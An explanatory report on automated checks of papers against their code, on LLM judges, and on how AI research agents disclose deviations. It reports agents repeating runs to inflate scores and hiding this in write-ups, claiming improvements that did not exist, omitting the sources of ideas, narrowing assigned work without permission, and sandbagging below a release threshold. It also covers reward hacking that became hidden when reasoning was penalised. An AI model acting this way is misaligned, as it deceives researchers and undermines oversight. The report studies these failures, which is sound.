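Measuring recall requires papers with mismatches that are already confirmed. Baumgärtner and Gurevych first collected 10,636 GitHub issues, which are public reports of problems with a repository, from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a mismatch, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. They also collected 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. GPT-5 extracted 132 possible mismatches from these reports, and the researchers kept 65 after reading them in the same way.

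GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked all 124 cases against the original papers and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 real mismatches from 72 papers: 51 differences, 29 paper omissions and 12 code omissions. About half concern the algorithm (25%) or the loss (24%). This last check may make the test slightly too easy, because it removed cases that neither model could confirm even when given a description of the mismatch. Similar models would probably have missed those cases in the test too.

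Real cases are scarce and come almost entirely from AI research, so Baumgärtner and Gurevych added 543 artificial ones from several fields. GPT-5 read a paper and its code, then changed the code so that it no longer matched the paper. A typical change removed about three lines from one file and added about two. In one biology paper, a program keeps the parts of a protein that lie within 20 ångströms of any atom of a smaller molecule. The altered code measures the distance from the molecule's centre instead.

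Each of 22 models received the paper, the code and the definition of a mismatch in a single prompt, and listed the mismatches it found. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether any of them matched the known mismatch.

### What the models missed

The best models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each found 43 of the 92 real mismatches, or 46.7%. The table breaks down their recall, with GPT-5 for comparison. The rows for types and file positions combine real and artificial cases.

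| Mismatches | GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real cases (92) | 41.3% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Real, from GitHub issues (42) | 54.8% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Real, from reproduction reports (50) | 30.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| All artificial cases (543) | 70.0% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Code omissions (67) | 70.1% | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Differences (475) | 68.0% | 63.8% | 56.4% |
| Paper omissions (93) | 51.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% |
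| Relevant code in the first 32,000 tokens | 77.5% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Relevant code after 131,000 tokens | 50.7% | 44.8% | 37.3% |

Paper omissions are the hardest type because the paper contains no statement to check against the code. The model has to work from the code and decide which unreported details matter, when many of them can reasonably be left out of a paper. In the FiLM case, the unreported sigmoid is one short operation in a whole repository. Paper omissions make up half of the cases from reproduction reports but only about a tenth of those from GitHub issues, which helps explain the gap between those two rows.

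Recall also falls when the relevant code comes late in a long prompt. The median paper and repository together take up about 57,000 tokens, and more than a quarter exceed 100,000. The relevant file fit in GPT-5's context in nearly every case, so when GPT-5 missed a mismatch, the code that showed it was usually in the prompt.

Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which largely appeared after the models' training data ended. The models may partly rely on having seen a paper or its code. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper from the prompt, the eight best models still found 20.8% of the real mismatches on average, down from 39.9% with it. Some of that success is legitimate, because a repository's readme file often describes the method. But a model can't remember an unpublished draft, so authors checking their own unpublished work can expect results closer to those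 for the 2025 papers.

### False alarms and unreported mismatches

A finding that matches no label in SciCoQA may still be correct, because the labels cover only mismatches that somebody had reported. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 such findings by hand, from 20 papers on language and computer vision. They confirmed 48 of 51 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 of 70 from GPT-5 and 69 of 103 from GPT-OSS 20B. Some of GPT-5's errors came from ambiguous passages or wrong assumptions about library functions. GPT-OSS 20B more often misread the code, for example by not matching a variable to its different name in the paper.

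The original labels and the confirmed findings, leaving out minor ones, came to 129 mismatches in the 20 papers, or more than six per paper. These papers may have more than most, because each entered the dataset only after somebody reported a problem with it. The three models found between 41% and 56% of the mismatches on this longer list. Their true recall is probably even lower, because the list can't include mismatches that all three models and every earlier reader missed.

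Each model also made correct findings that neither of the others made: 23 for GPT-5, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 for GPT-OSS 20B. Running several models should therefore find more mismatches than running one, although a weaker model adds more false alarms.

### Searching in both directions

A model working alone tends to look for the paper's claims in the code, which is a poor way to find steps the paper never mentions. *Dude*, a system published in September 2026, divides the search among several agents. One lists the checkable claims in the paper, and another looks for each in the code. A third looks through the code for important steps that aren't on the list, and a fourth looks for those steps in the paper.

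Papers often describe a step in general terms, and an agent may raise a false alarm by assuming a more specific version than the text supports. For example, if a paper says only that it normalises features, an agent might assume L2 normalisation and object when the code uses L1. To prevent this, one agent checks each objection against the paper and clarifies the claim, and another then checks the code again. By default, they do this for up to two rounds.

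In the other direction, the main risk is reporting trivial details. The agent that reads the code has guidance on what counts as important in each of SciCoQA's six categories, and the agent that reads the paper discards steps that matter little to that study. For example, storing numbers at low precision matters in a paper about shrinking models, but probably not in one about a new network design.

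The next table shows results with GPT-5.4 on SciCoQA's 92 real cases. The counts were calculated from the published percentages. Invalid and trivial findings count as false alarms, while correct findings without a label count as neither detections nor false alarms.

| Set-up | Mismatches found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 (58.7%) | 5 | 91.5% |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 59 (64.1%) | 11 | 84.3% |
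| Several agents, without safeguards | 69 (75.0%) | 24 | 74.2% |
| Full system without the discussion rounds | 69 (75.0%) | 10 | 87.3% |
| Full system without the filters | 75 (81.5%) | 26 | 74.3% |
| Full system | 74 (80.4%) | 5 | 93.7% |

The filters removed 21 false alarms with a net loss of one real mismatch. The full system used only 7% more tokens than the single agent. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, recall rose from 52.2% to 75.0%. Across four models, the average gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points, as expected from adding a search that starts from the code.

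These appear to be the highest published scores on the real cases, and nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026. The single agent's 58.7% can't be compared directly with the earlier best of 46.7%, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did the judging this time and the agent could search the files. Comparisons within the table are fairer, but the agents' guidance follows SciCoQA's own categories, which may help them more on this test than elsewhere. One agent can also search the web for work that a paper cites. It could have come across an answer, because the GitHub issues behind 42 of the cases are public, but there is no evidence that it did.

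A separate trial on 20 papers from ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026 avoids some of these problems. The full system made 45 valid findings and the single agent made 29, with 3 invalid findings each. Nobody knows how many mismatches those papers contain, so the trial supports the full system's gain over the single agent but can't be used to estimate recall.

### Using users' complaints as an answer key

Confirming mismatches by hand limits the size of a test. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub issues instead, which took much less manual work and allowed it to cover 7,553 reported problems in 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. If users had already closed an issue, the researchers restored the repository to its state just before the report. They also removed the later edit history and blocked internet access so agents could not look up the answers. The agents read the paper and code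 without running anything, then ranked the problems a user would be most likely to meet.

Codex running GPT-5.5 was the best of the four agents. For 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, at least one of its top ten findings was related to a problem that a user had reported. A finding could count as related even if it pointed to the right evaluation script but named the wrong fault in it. The agent correctly identified the exact problem for at least one user report in 59.7% of the papers, but did so for only 25.4% of all the reported problems.

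Most of these problems, such as missing files, broken installations and unclear instructions, also aren't mismatches between paper and code. When Li and colleagues withheld the paper, the share of problems the agent identified exactly fell only from 25.4% to 20.9%, and the share under the looser standard fell from 58.1% to 57.0%. By contrast, removing the paper in SciCoQA cut recall on real cases by about half. Li and colleagues also examined 89 top-ranked findings that matched no reported issue. All had plausible evidence in the repository, but only three concerned a conflict between the paper's experimental protocol and the code.

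The figure of roughly 90% therefore shows that agents can cheaply direct a reader to a problematic part of a repository, but not that they have overcome the low recall in SciCoQA. The agents did best on setup faults, which often leave visible signs in the files. They did worse on wrong numbers and on crashes late in a run, which usually can't be found without running the code.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents kept reporting a problem after it was fixed. The agents did so in at most 3.5% of cases. This is reassuring but narrow, because the test doesn't count false alarms about anything else.

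### Why recall reaches 99% on another benchmark

AI systems did much better on a benchmark from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which tests how well AI systems find errors in studies of public policies, such as taxes and regulations. On papers with a single known error, the first reasoning models had found about 30% of errors eighteen months earlier. By February 2026 the best system found about five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

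Newer models explain only part of the gap between this result and SciCoQA's 46.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models on SciCoQA, came out in February 2026, when the best recall on CRED was about 83%. So the best scores on the two tests differed by more than 35 points for systems of about the same age.

Much of the rest is probably due to how the testers obtained the errors. Papers with exactly one known error are hard to find, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott probably planted theirs, and SciCoQA suggests that planted errors are easier to detect. Its eight best models found an average of 52.5% of the artificial mismatches but 39.9% of the real ones, with the same prompt and judge. GPT-5 had the largest gap, 70.0% against 41.3%, though it had an advantage because it wrote the artificial cases. The artificial set contains fewer paper omissions, but this would explain only about three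 points of GPT-5's 29-point gap if its recall for each type of mismatch were the same in both sets. A more likely reason is that planted errors are designed to contradict a specific passage, while real mismatches are ones the researchers had already missed.

The search method also affects the results. In SciCoQA, the models had to answer from one long prompt. An agent can open files one at a time, follow a function to where the program uses it, and sometimes test a suspected mismatch by running a small program, as AuditOwl does. Dividing the search among agents added 22 points with the same model, GPT-5.4. Codex is a coding agent, so the leading system on CRED may have had similar advantages.

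CRED also covers research errors in general, and some of these, such as a result that contradicts its own table, can be found without comparing the paper with code. The 99% does not measure false alarms; Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier system, Codex 5.5. They also found that recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and that the systems' stated confidence is too unreliable to use for deciding when a person can skip the check.

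The 80% from two-way search is a better guide for real mismatches than the 99%. It may still be too high for a new paper with a large repository, because the test contains only mismatches that people had already found.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a paper has three mismatches and a model finds each with a probability of 46.7%. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them escape is

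(1 − 0.467)³ = 0.533³ ≈ 0.15

At a recall of 46.7%, the model would report no mismatches for about one in seven papers that contain three. It would find all three in only about 10% of these papers (0.467³), so even a report that lists some mismatches would usually be incomplete. At a recall of 80.4%, the chance of missing all three falls below 1%, but the chance of finding all three is still only 52%.

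A model's chances of finding each mismatch in a paper are probably not independent, because what makes one hard to find often affects the others. Mismatches in the same paper share a repository, which may be very long, and a publication date, which may fall after the model's training data ended. A model that misunderstands how the program is organised may miss all of them.

Suppose, for example, that half of all papers are easy, with a recall of 80%, and half are hard, with a recall of 13.4%. Average recall is still 46.7%, but the model would miss all three mismatches in 0.8% of the easy papers and about 65% of the hard ones. That is 33% overall, more than twice the first estimate.

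Two independent checks that each find 46.7% of mismatches would together find about 72%, but a second run of the same model will probably repeat many of the first run's mistakes. A different model is more likely to find mismatches that the first one missed.

### How much depends on the judge

Most of these scores rely on an LLM judge to decide whether a finding is correct or matches a known error. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested their judge, GPT-OSS 20B, on 1,039 findings that they had labelled by hand. It had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.5%. Another candidate, Qwen3 32B, scored 70.0%, so using it could have changed the published results considerably.

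The choice of judge matters even more when it grades whole papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*, which GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had already graded for integrity. Opus 5.5 used the same instructions, grading items and scoring program, but ran in different agent software with different limits on file access. It passed 12 papers, while Astra had passed 6. The two disagreed on eight papers, of which Opus 5.5 passed seven and Astra passed one.

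Opus 5.5 was the more lenient judge. On average it failed 5.4 percentage points fewer of the integrity items, or roughly one of the about 18 items per paper. Because a single failed item fails a paper, this was enough to double the number of passes. Random variation is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because each judge nearly always gave the same answers on repeated gradings.

Both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order. Papers by OpenAI's agents failed the fewest items (3.5% according to Astra and 1.3% according to Opus 5.5), followed by those by Anthropic's agents (16.7% and 8.1%) and by agents running open-weight models (27.6% and 23.9%). This agreement is encouraging, but there are only six possible orderings, so two judges would sometimes agree by chance. The Anthropic judge also ranked OpenAI's agents first, which makes their lead harder to dismiss as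 an OpenAI judge's preference for its own company's agents.

Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could indicate favouritism, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not have people settle the 438 items the judges disagreed on, so the experiment shows that the pass rate depends on the judge, but not which judge was closer to the truth.

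### Before submission

Authors are in the best position to use an automated review because they know the code, have the run records and can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes. A review is also cheap, averaging $1.26 with GPT-5.5 and $0.29 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the tests by Li and colleagues. The best time to run one is after the text and code have settled but while the authors can still rerun an experiment.

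The evidence favours searching both from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper, using models from more than one developer, and giving an agent a large repository in parts. Authors should also include the configuration and logs from the reported runs. Starting from the code is especially useful to them because it produces a list of steps that the paper doesn't mention. They can judge which steps affect the results, or switch a step off to find out. They should still read the methods section themselves, even if the models find no discrepancies.

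### At peer review

Reviewers have less time than authors and know the code less well, so they gain most from a short list of places to look. For more than 60% of papers in the tests by Li and colleagues, at least one of the agent's top two findings was related to a reported problem. A reviewer could open the lines of code cited in those findings and ask the authors about them.

The models' findings are not accurate enough to justify rejecting a paper automatically. In SciCoQA, GPT-5 listed 4.6 mismatches per paper, and about 12% of its findings in the hand-checked papers were wrong. At that rate, it would produce roughly one false finding for every two papers, or about 2,800 at a conference with 5,000 submissions. The two-way search on newer papers produced 3 false findings in 20 papers, which would still mean about 750 at the same conference. Authors therefore need a chance to reply before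 a finding counts against them.

A report that lists no mismatches shouldn't count in a paper's favour, particularly if automated review becomes routine. If authors have already run a checker and fixed what it found, the mismatches left in their paper will mostly be ones it misses. A reviewer who runs the same checker will learn little, and would do better to use a different one. If a conference wants to compare papers by their checker results, it should use the same checker and instructions for all of them.

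## How an agent should disclose what it changed

Comparing a paper with its code reveals only some of the changes readers need to know about. If an agent plans five training runs, drops the worst one and writes that it averaged four, the paper may match the scoring script. Readers will learn about the dropped run only if the agent discloses it or somebody checks the run records.

### What belongs in a deviation log

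A deviation log is a file in which an agent records each departure from the plan. Each entry should include what the agent planned, what it did instead and why, when it decided, whether it already knew results that the change could affect, who approved the change, and which statements in the paper depend on it.

In an invented example, a team tests a new training method against a baseline that scores 70.0. The plan is to train with five random seeds and report the mean score. Four runs score 71.2, 70.8, 71.5 and 70.9. In the fifth, training diverges, meaning that the model's errors grow instead of shrinking, and the score is 62.1. The mean without that run is

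(71.2 + 70.8 + 71.5 + 70.9) / 4 = 284.4 / 4 = 71.1

and the mean with it is

(284.4 + 62.1) / 5 = 346.5 / 5 = 69.3

So the new method beats the baseline by 1.1 points if one run is excluded and trails it by 0.7 if all five are counted. Excluding the run also makes the result look more certain. If the baseline score is treated as exact, the usual 95% confidence interval for the four runs is 70.6 to 71.6, entirely above the baseline. For all five it is 64.3 to 74.3, which leaves open which method is better. The formula is unreliable with so few runs and one extreme score, but the difference between the two intervals is real.

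Suppose the agent would like to leave out the fifth run. Its log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned | Train with seeds 1 to 5 and report the mean of all five scores |
| Done | Trained all five. Seed 5 diverged and scored 62.1. The draft results table uses seeds 1 to 4 |
| Reason | The mean of all five hides how well the method does when training succeeds. No hardware or software fault found. The plan has no rule for runs that diverge |
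| Decided | 12 May, 15:40. The last run ended at 15:05 |
| Results known | Yes, all five scores and the baseline |
| Approved by | Nobody yet. Sent to the study lead at 15:45 |
| Statements affected | "Beats the baseline" in the abstract, the number of seeds in the methods section, the main results table |

If the study lead replies that the paper must give both means, the agent should add the reply as a new entry and leave the old one as it was. An honest sentence for the methods section would then be:

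"We ran all five planned seeds, and one diverged (62.1). The mean of all five runs is 69.3. We also report the mean of the other four (71.1), a comparison we chose after seeing the scores."

The abstract can no longer claim that the method beats the baseline, but it could say that the method scored higher in four of five runs and failed in the other. "We report the mean of four seeds" would also be true of the draft table, but it would omit the failure and the reason only four seeds were averaged.

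Leaving the run out could have been legitimate if the plan had included a rule for replacing runs that diverge and the team had also applied it to the baseline. It could also have been legitimate if the log had shown that a disk filled up during the fifth run, and a rerun with the same seed had finished normally. Even with a replacement rule, readers would want to know that the method sometimes diverges. Five runs are too few to estimate how often. With one failure in five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

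The entry on known results matters even when no run fails. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true mean, so if an agent drops it, the mean of the other four is on average about 0.29 standard deviations (1.16 / 4) too high. If the agent chooses which run to drop before seeing any scores, the expected mean doesn't change.

### How often people report their deviations

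Psychologists have more experience with this problem than machine-learning researchers because many of them preregister their studies, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Willroth and Atherton (2024) accept that researchers often have legitimate reasons to deviate from the plan, but propose a standard template for reporting deviations because readers can't otherwise tell planned work from unplanned work.

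Many authors don't disclose deviations from their preregistered plans. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe an Institute for Replication project in which 67 teams re-examined 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the 67 reports concerned articles with a preregistered study. In 42 of these 50 (84%), the authors had deviated from their plan at least once, and in 17 of the 42 (40.5%) they disclosed none of their deviations. In the other 25, they disclosed at least one but not necessarily all, so they gave a complete account in at most about 60% of the 42.

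The most common deviations were in the study's design or in which parts of it the authors reported, followed by changes to the statistical model. Brodeur and colleagues don't classify the undisclosed deviations by seriousness, and some were probably harmless.

A vague plan also hides deviations, because nobody can deviate from a plan on a point it leaves open. More than 90% of the preregistrations specified the statistical model, the sample size and the rules for including or excluding data, but fewer than half described how the authors would clean the data. In the seed example, a plan to train with "several seeds" would have let the agent drop the fifth run without deviating. An agent needs very little time to write a specific plan, which should give the number of runs, the rule for failed runs, the metric, and how the agent will choose the version it reports.

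Reporting a deviation doesn't undo its effect on the statistics. A significance test has a known error rate only if the researchers would have followed the same procedure whatever the data showed. If they change the procedure after seeing the data, the true error rate is usually higher. Readers who learn of the change know to trust the result less, but they can't work out how much less.

### Notes made at the time and accounts written later

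A note the agent writes when it makes a decision is better evidence of its reasoning than an explanation it writes three weeks later, even if the wording is identical. The note records what the agent knew and wanted before it had a paper to defend. The later explanation may be sincere, but the agent has to reconstruct its reasoning from the files, and by then it knows which explanation would make the paper look best.

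This problem is worse for an agent than for a person, because the stage that writes the paper may have no record of the original decision. If asked why the fifth seed is missing, the model can easily give a plausible reason, such as a hardware fault. An agent that reconstructs an entry should mark it as reconstructed, date it and list the files it relied on. If those files don't show the reason, the agent should write "reason unknown".

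Automatic run records can confirm when a run started and finished, but not why the agent discarded it, so they work best together with the log. In the seed example, the run record would show that the last run ended at 15:05, which would cast doubt on a log entry where the agent claimed to have decided on four seeds in advance.

The log also has to be hard to alter. Some teams in the study by Brodeur and colleagues found that authors' data and code appeared to have changed after publication, which makes it difficult to tell whether a discrepancy was there from the start. Most of the material was on the Open Science Framework, where files in ordinary project storage remain editable. Brodeur and colleagues recommend repositories that keep permanent versions, such as Zenodo or Harvard Dataverse. For an agent's log, the simplest protection is to let the agent add entries but not delete them.

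### Disclosure and permission

An agent can disclose a change it had no right to make. In a third of the runs Lee and colleagues read, the agent had narrowed the assigned work without permission. A paper from such a run may describe the smaller study accurately, but the person who asked for the larger study still didn't get it.

A change can also be approved but never disclosed. If a study lead approves leaving out the fifth seed and the paper never mentions it, the agent has acted within its authority, but readers are no better informed than if it had acted alone. An agent normally needs to get permission from the person directing the work and make sure the change is disclosed to everyone who relies on the paper.

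An agent that asked about every small change would be nearly useless. It's reasonable to expect it to ask first if a change would be hard to reverse, such as deleting a dataset, or would alter what the paper can claim, such as replacing the baseline. It can draft a table from four of the five seeds without asking, as long as it keeps the fifth result and flags the choice, because somebody can restore the run in a minute. It should ask before submitting the paper with that table.

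The agent should record in the approval field who approved the change, whether the approver was another agent, and what the approver knew at the time. A study lead who has seen that only one option beats the baseline has the same temptation as the agent to choose it, so approval at that point is weaker evidence of a sound choice than approval before the runs began.

### What agents have disclosed

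The clearest case of poor disclosure by agents comes from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5's method achieved none, although Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up.

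When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, they then submitted the best result for each dataset. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The transcripts show that both agents had recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

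The inflation can be large. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best run will score about 0.77 points above the true average. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset adds another distortion, because the scores in the final table may come from different runs rather than from a single model.

Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so comparing the text with the code might have found nothing wrong. A log entry stating the number of runs and how the agents chose among them would have exposed the problem. Owen and Bye also can't tell how far the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts do show that the honest explanation existed when the agents made the decision, and that it was missing or barely visible in the text for readers.

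The agents also did not disclose where their ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, achieved the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for that name, but its write-up did not mention SDPO. The reason field in a log should therefore record where an idea came from as well as why the agent made the change.

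Agents sometimes correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, sharing them on a server and reviewing one another's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. We can't calculate a rate of honesty from this because we don't know how many of the other 42 agents had made claims that needed correcting.

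That experiment favoured candour by giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In a blind comparison by two Gemini models, 202 of the agents' papers scored 2.08 points higher out of 10 than similar human papers for how well their claims fitted the evidence. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. The other 34 laboratories' scores did not differ significantly from those of the human papers, so the way people organise agents' work may matter as much as the model.

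In another case, a warning prompted the correction. An agent editing a journal for other agents read the code behind three submissions and found that in each case the code did not do what the submission claimed. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor announced this, another agent checked its own submission, found that the test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

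### How penalties and rewards affect disclosure

An agent may gain nothing by disclosing a weakness. In the same experiment, AI referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had described the limitation. The journal's editor said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If scores from referees like these decided which drafts to keep, an agent could do better by leaving the limitation out.

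Developers can create the same incentive during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended) had also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features associated with them became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

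If that 26% accurately reflects the rise in shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty had taught the model to mention its shortcuts less often, but not to take fewer. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the explanation, although the evidence is only one small run of each kind. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

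A report to readers differs from reasoning, but the lesson probably applies to both. If a team marks down every paper that has a deviation log and can't catch unlogged deviations, it should expect agents to log fewer of them.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a second text, called a confession, after it answers. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut can't lower the reward for the original answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide the shortcut.

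Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the model might not learn to deceive the second judge too. Suppose a false denial fools the judge half the time, and the judge accepts an honest admission with evidence 90% of the time. The expected reward is then 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for lying. An admission is usually easy to prove because the model can point to what it did. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

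OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence with the wrong number of words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting wrong counts in the answers. But the confessions, graded by the same weak judge, became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

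OpenAI gave a version of GPT-5 Thinking a fairly small amount of training to confess when it breaks an instruction. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI puts the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess at 4.4%. The wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, including those with no misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases. The researchers did not test whether it would confess to dropping a seed or changing a metric in a research paper.

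The confessions also show which parts of a deviation log an agent is likely to find difficult. In one test, a model read that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a motive to do badly on purpose. Barak and colleagues found that after training it often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. A similar log entry would record the action but omit the reason. They also identified confessions in which the model mentioned the bad behaviour only under "uncertainties", without conceding that it had broken an instruction. The equivalent log entry would record the change but not connect it to any claim in the paper.

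### What conferences, journals and developers require

Current rules mostly require authors to declare that they used AI and take responsibility for the result, with less emphasis on what the AI changed. Under ICLR's 2026 policy, authors must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what they submit. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether the paper describes any use of language models that is an important, original or non-standard part of its core methods. Use for writing and editing alone is exempt. An author could satisfy either requirement without revealing that an agent had dropped a random seed.

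A declaration by Alfaqeeh and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of the usual format. Its heading covers only the use of AI in writing, but the authors also disclose that Claude helped with data-analysis code and with checking their labels against the written labelling rules. They state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it.

The paper separately reports that the annotators revised four labels after a consistency review, and it gives their agreement before and after. This appears to be the review that Claude helped with. If so, a reader has to combine two distant passages to learn that an AI system may have influenced some of the human labels. The authors hid nothing, and readers can see the effect on the results, but a log entry listing the affected statements would have put these facts in one place.

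Authors will find it difficult to take responsibility for an agent's changes without this kind of detail. An author who signs a general statement about AI use may never have heard of the fifth seed. If the author also has to approve each deviation that affects a claim, the signature means that a person saw the decision and accepted it. An agent can't give that approval instead, because a journal has no practical way to hold it to account.

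AI developers publish standards for their models too. OpenAI says it wants its models to "truthfully report on their actions". The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes honesty about what one did and didn't do, and about one's mistakes, among the standards of good professional work. The InnovationEval write-ups by Fable 5 and Sol fell short of these standards, so a written standard is not enough. A team that wants a deviation log should ask for one and specify its fields.

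### Objections to relying on an agent's log

An agent may make hundreds of small changes in a study, and a reader who has to search a log of all of them for the missing seed is hardly better off than one with no log. Brodeur and colleagues found something similar with README files, which explain how to use a set of data and code. An unclear README was apparently no better than none. Teams fully reproduced the results from the final dataset in 14 of the 16 cases with a clear README, 14 of the 29 with an unclear one, and 11 of the 22 with none. The groups are small, and authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

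The agent should log every change it makes, and the paper should include the entries that affect its statements. If only five of 200 entries do, those five belong in the methods section or a table next to it, and the rest can stay in the repository. A change that reverses the main result should also appear beside that result. Because the agent may misjudge which statements an entry affects, a person or a second model should read a random sample of the entries it marked as harmless.

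Agents may also disclose problems instead of fixing them. Lee and colleagues saw agents document unmet requirements that they might have fixed, and OpenAI concedes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. A team can guard against this by requiring the agent to state in each entry how much time and money a fix would take. If the agent could investigate the divergent seed in an hour, the team should normally tell it to do so. If five more runs would cost $50,000, an honest description of the failure may be the best available option. Some faults should stop publication however clearly the agent describes them. In the 936-agent experiment, for example, the agent withdrew its paper because of leaked answers.

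An agent's account of what it did is also weak evidence, but how weak depends on what the account contains. An admission that weakens the paper is fairly credible because the agent had little to gain from inventing it, and it also shows an auditor where to look. An empty log is much weaker evidence. In InnovationEval, an auditor could have found the undisclosed repeats by counting the training runs in the computing records, without asking the agents.

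Honest agents will also leave things out. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake, and Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question truthfully and still omit a problem nobody asked about. When Claude Fable 5 reported "41/41" completed experiments, it had not detected that any were missing, so it had no deviation to log. Catching such a gap requires a plan that the agent saved before the first run and could not edit afterwards.
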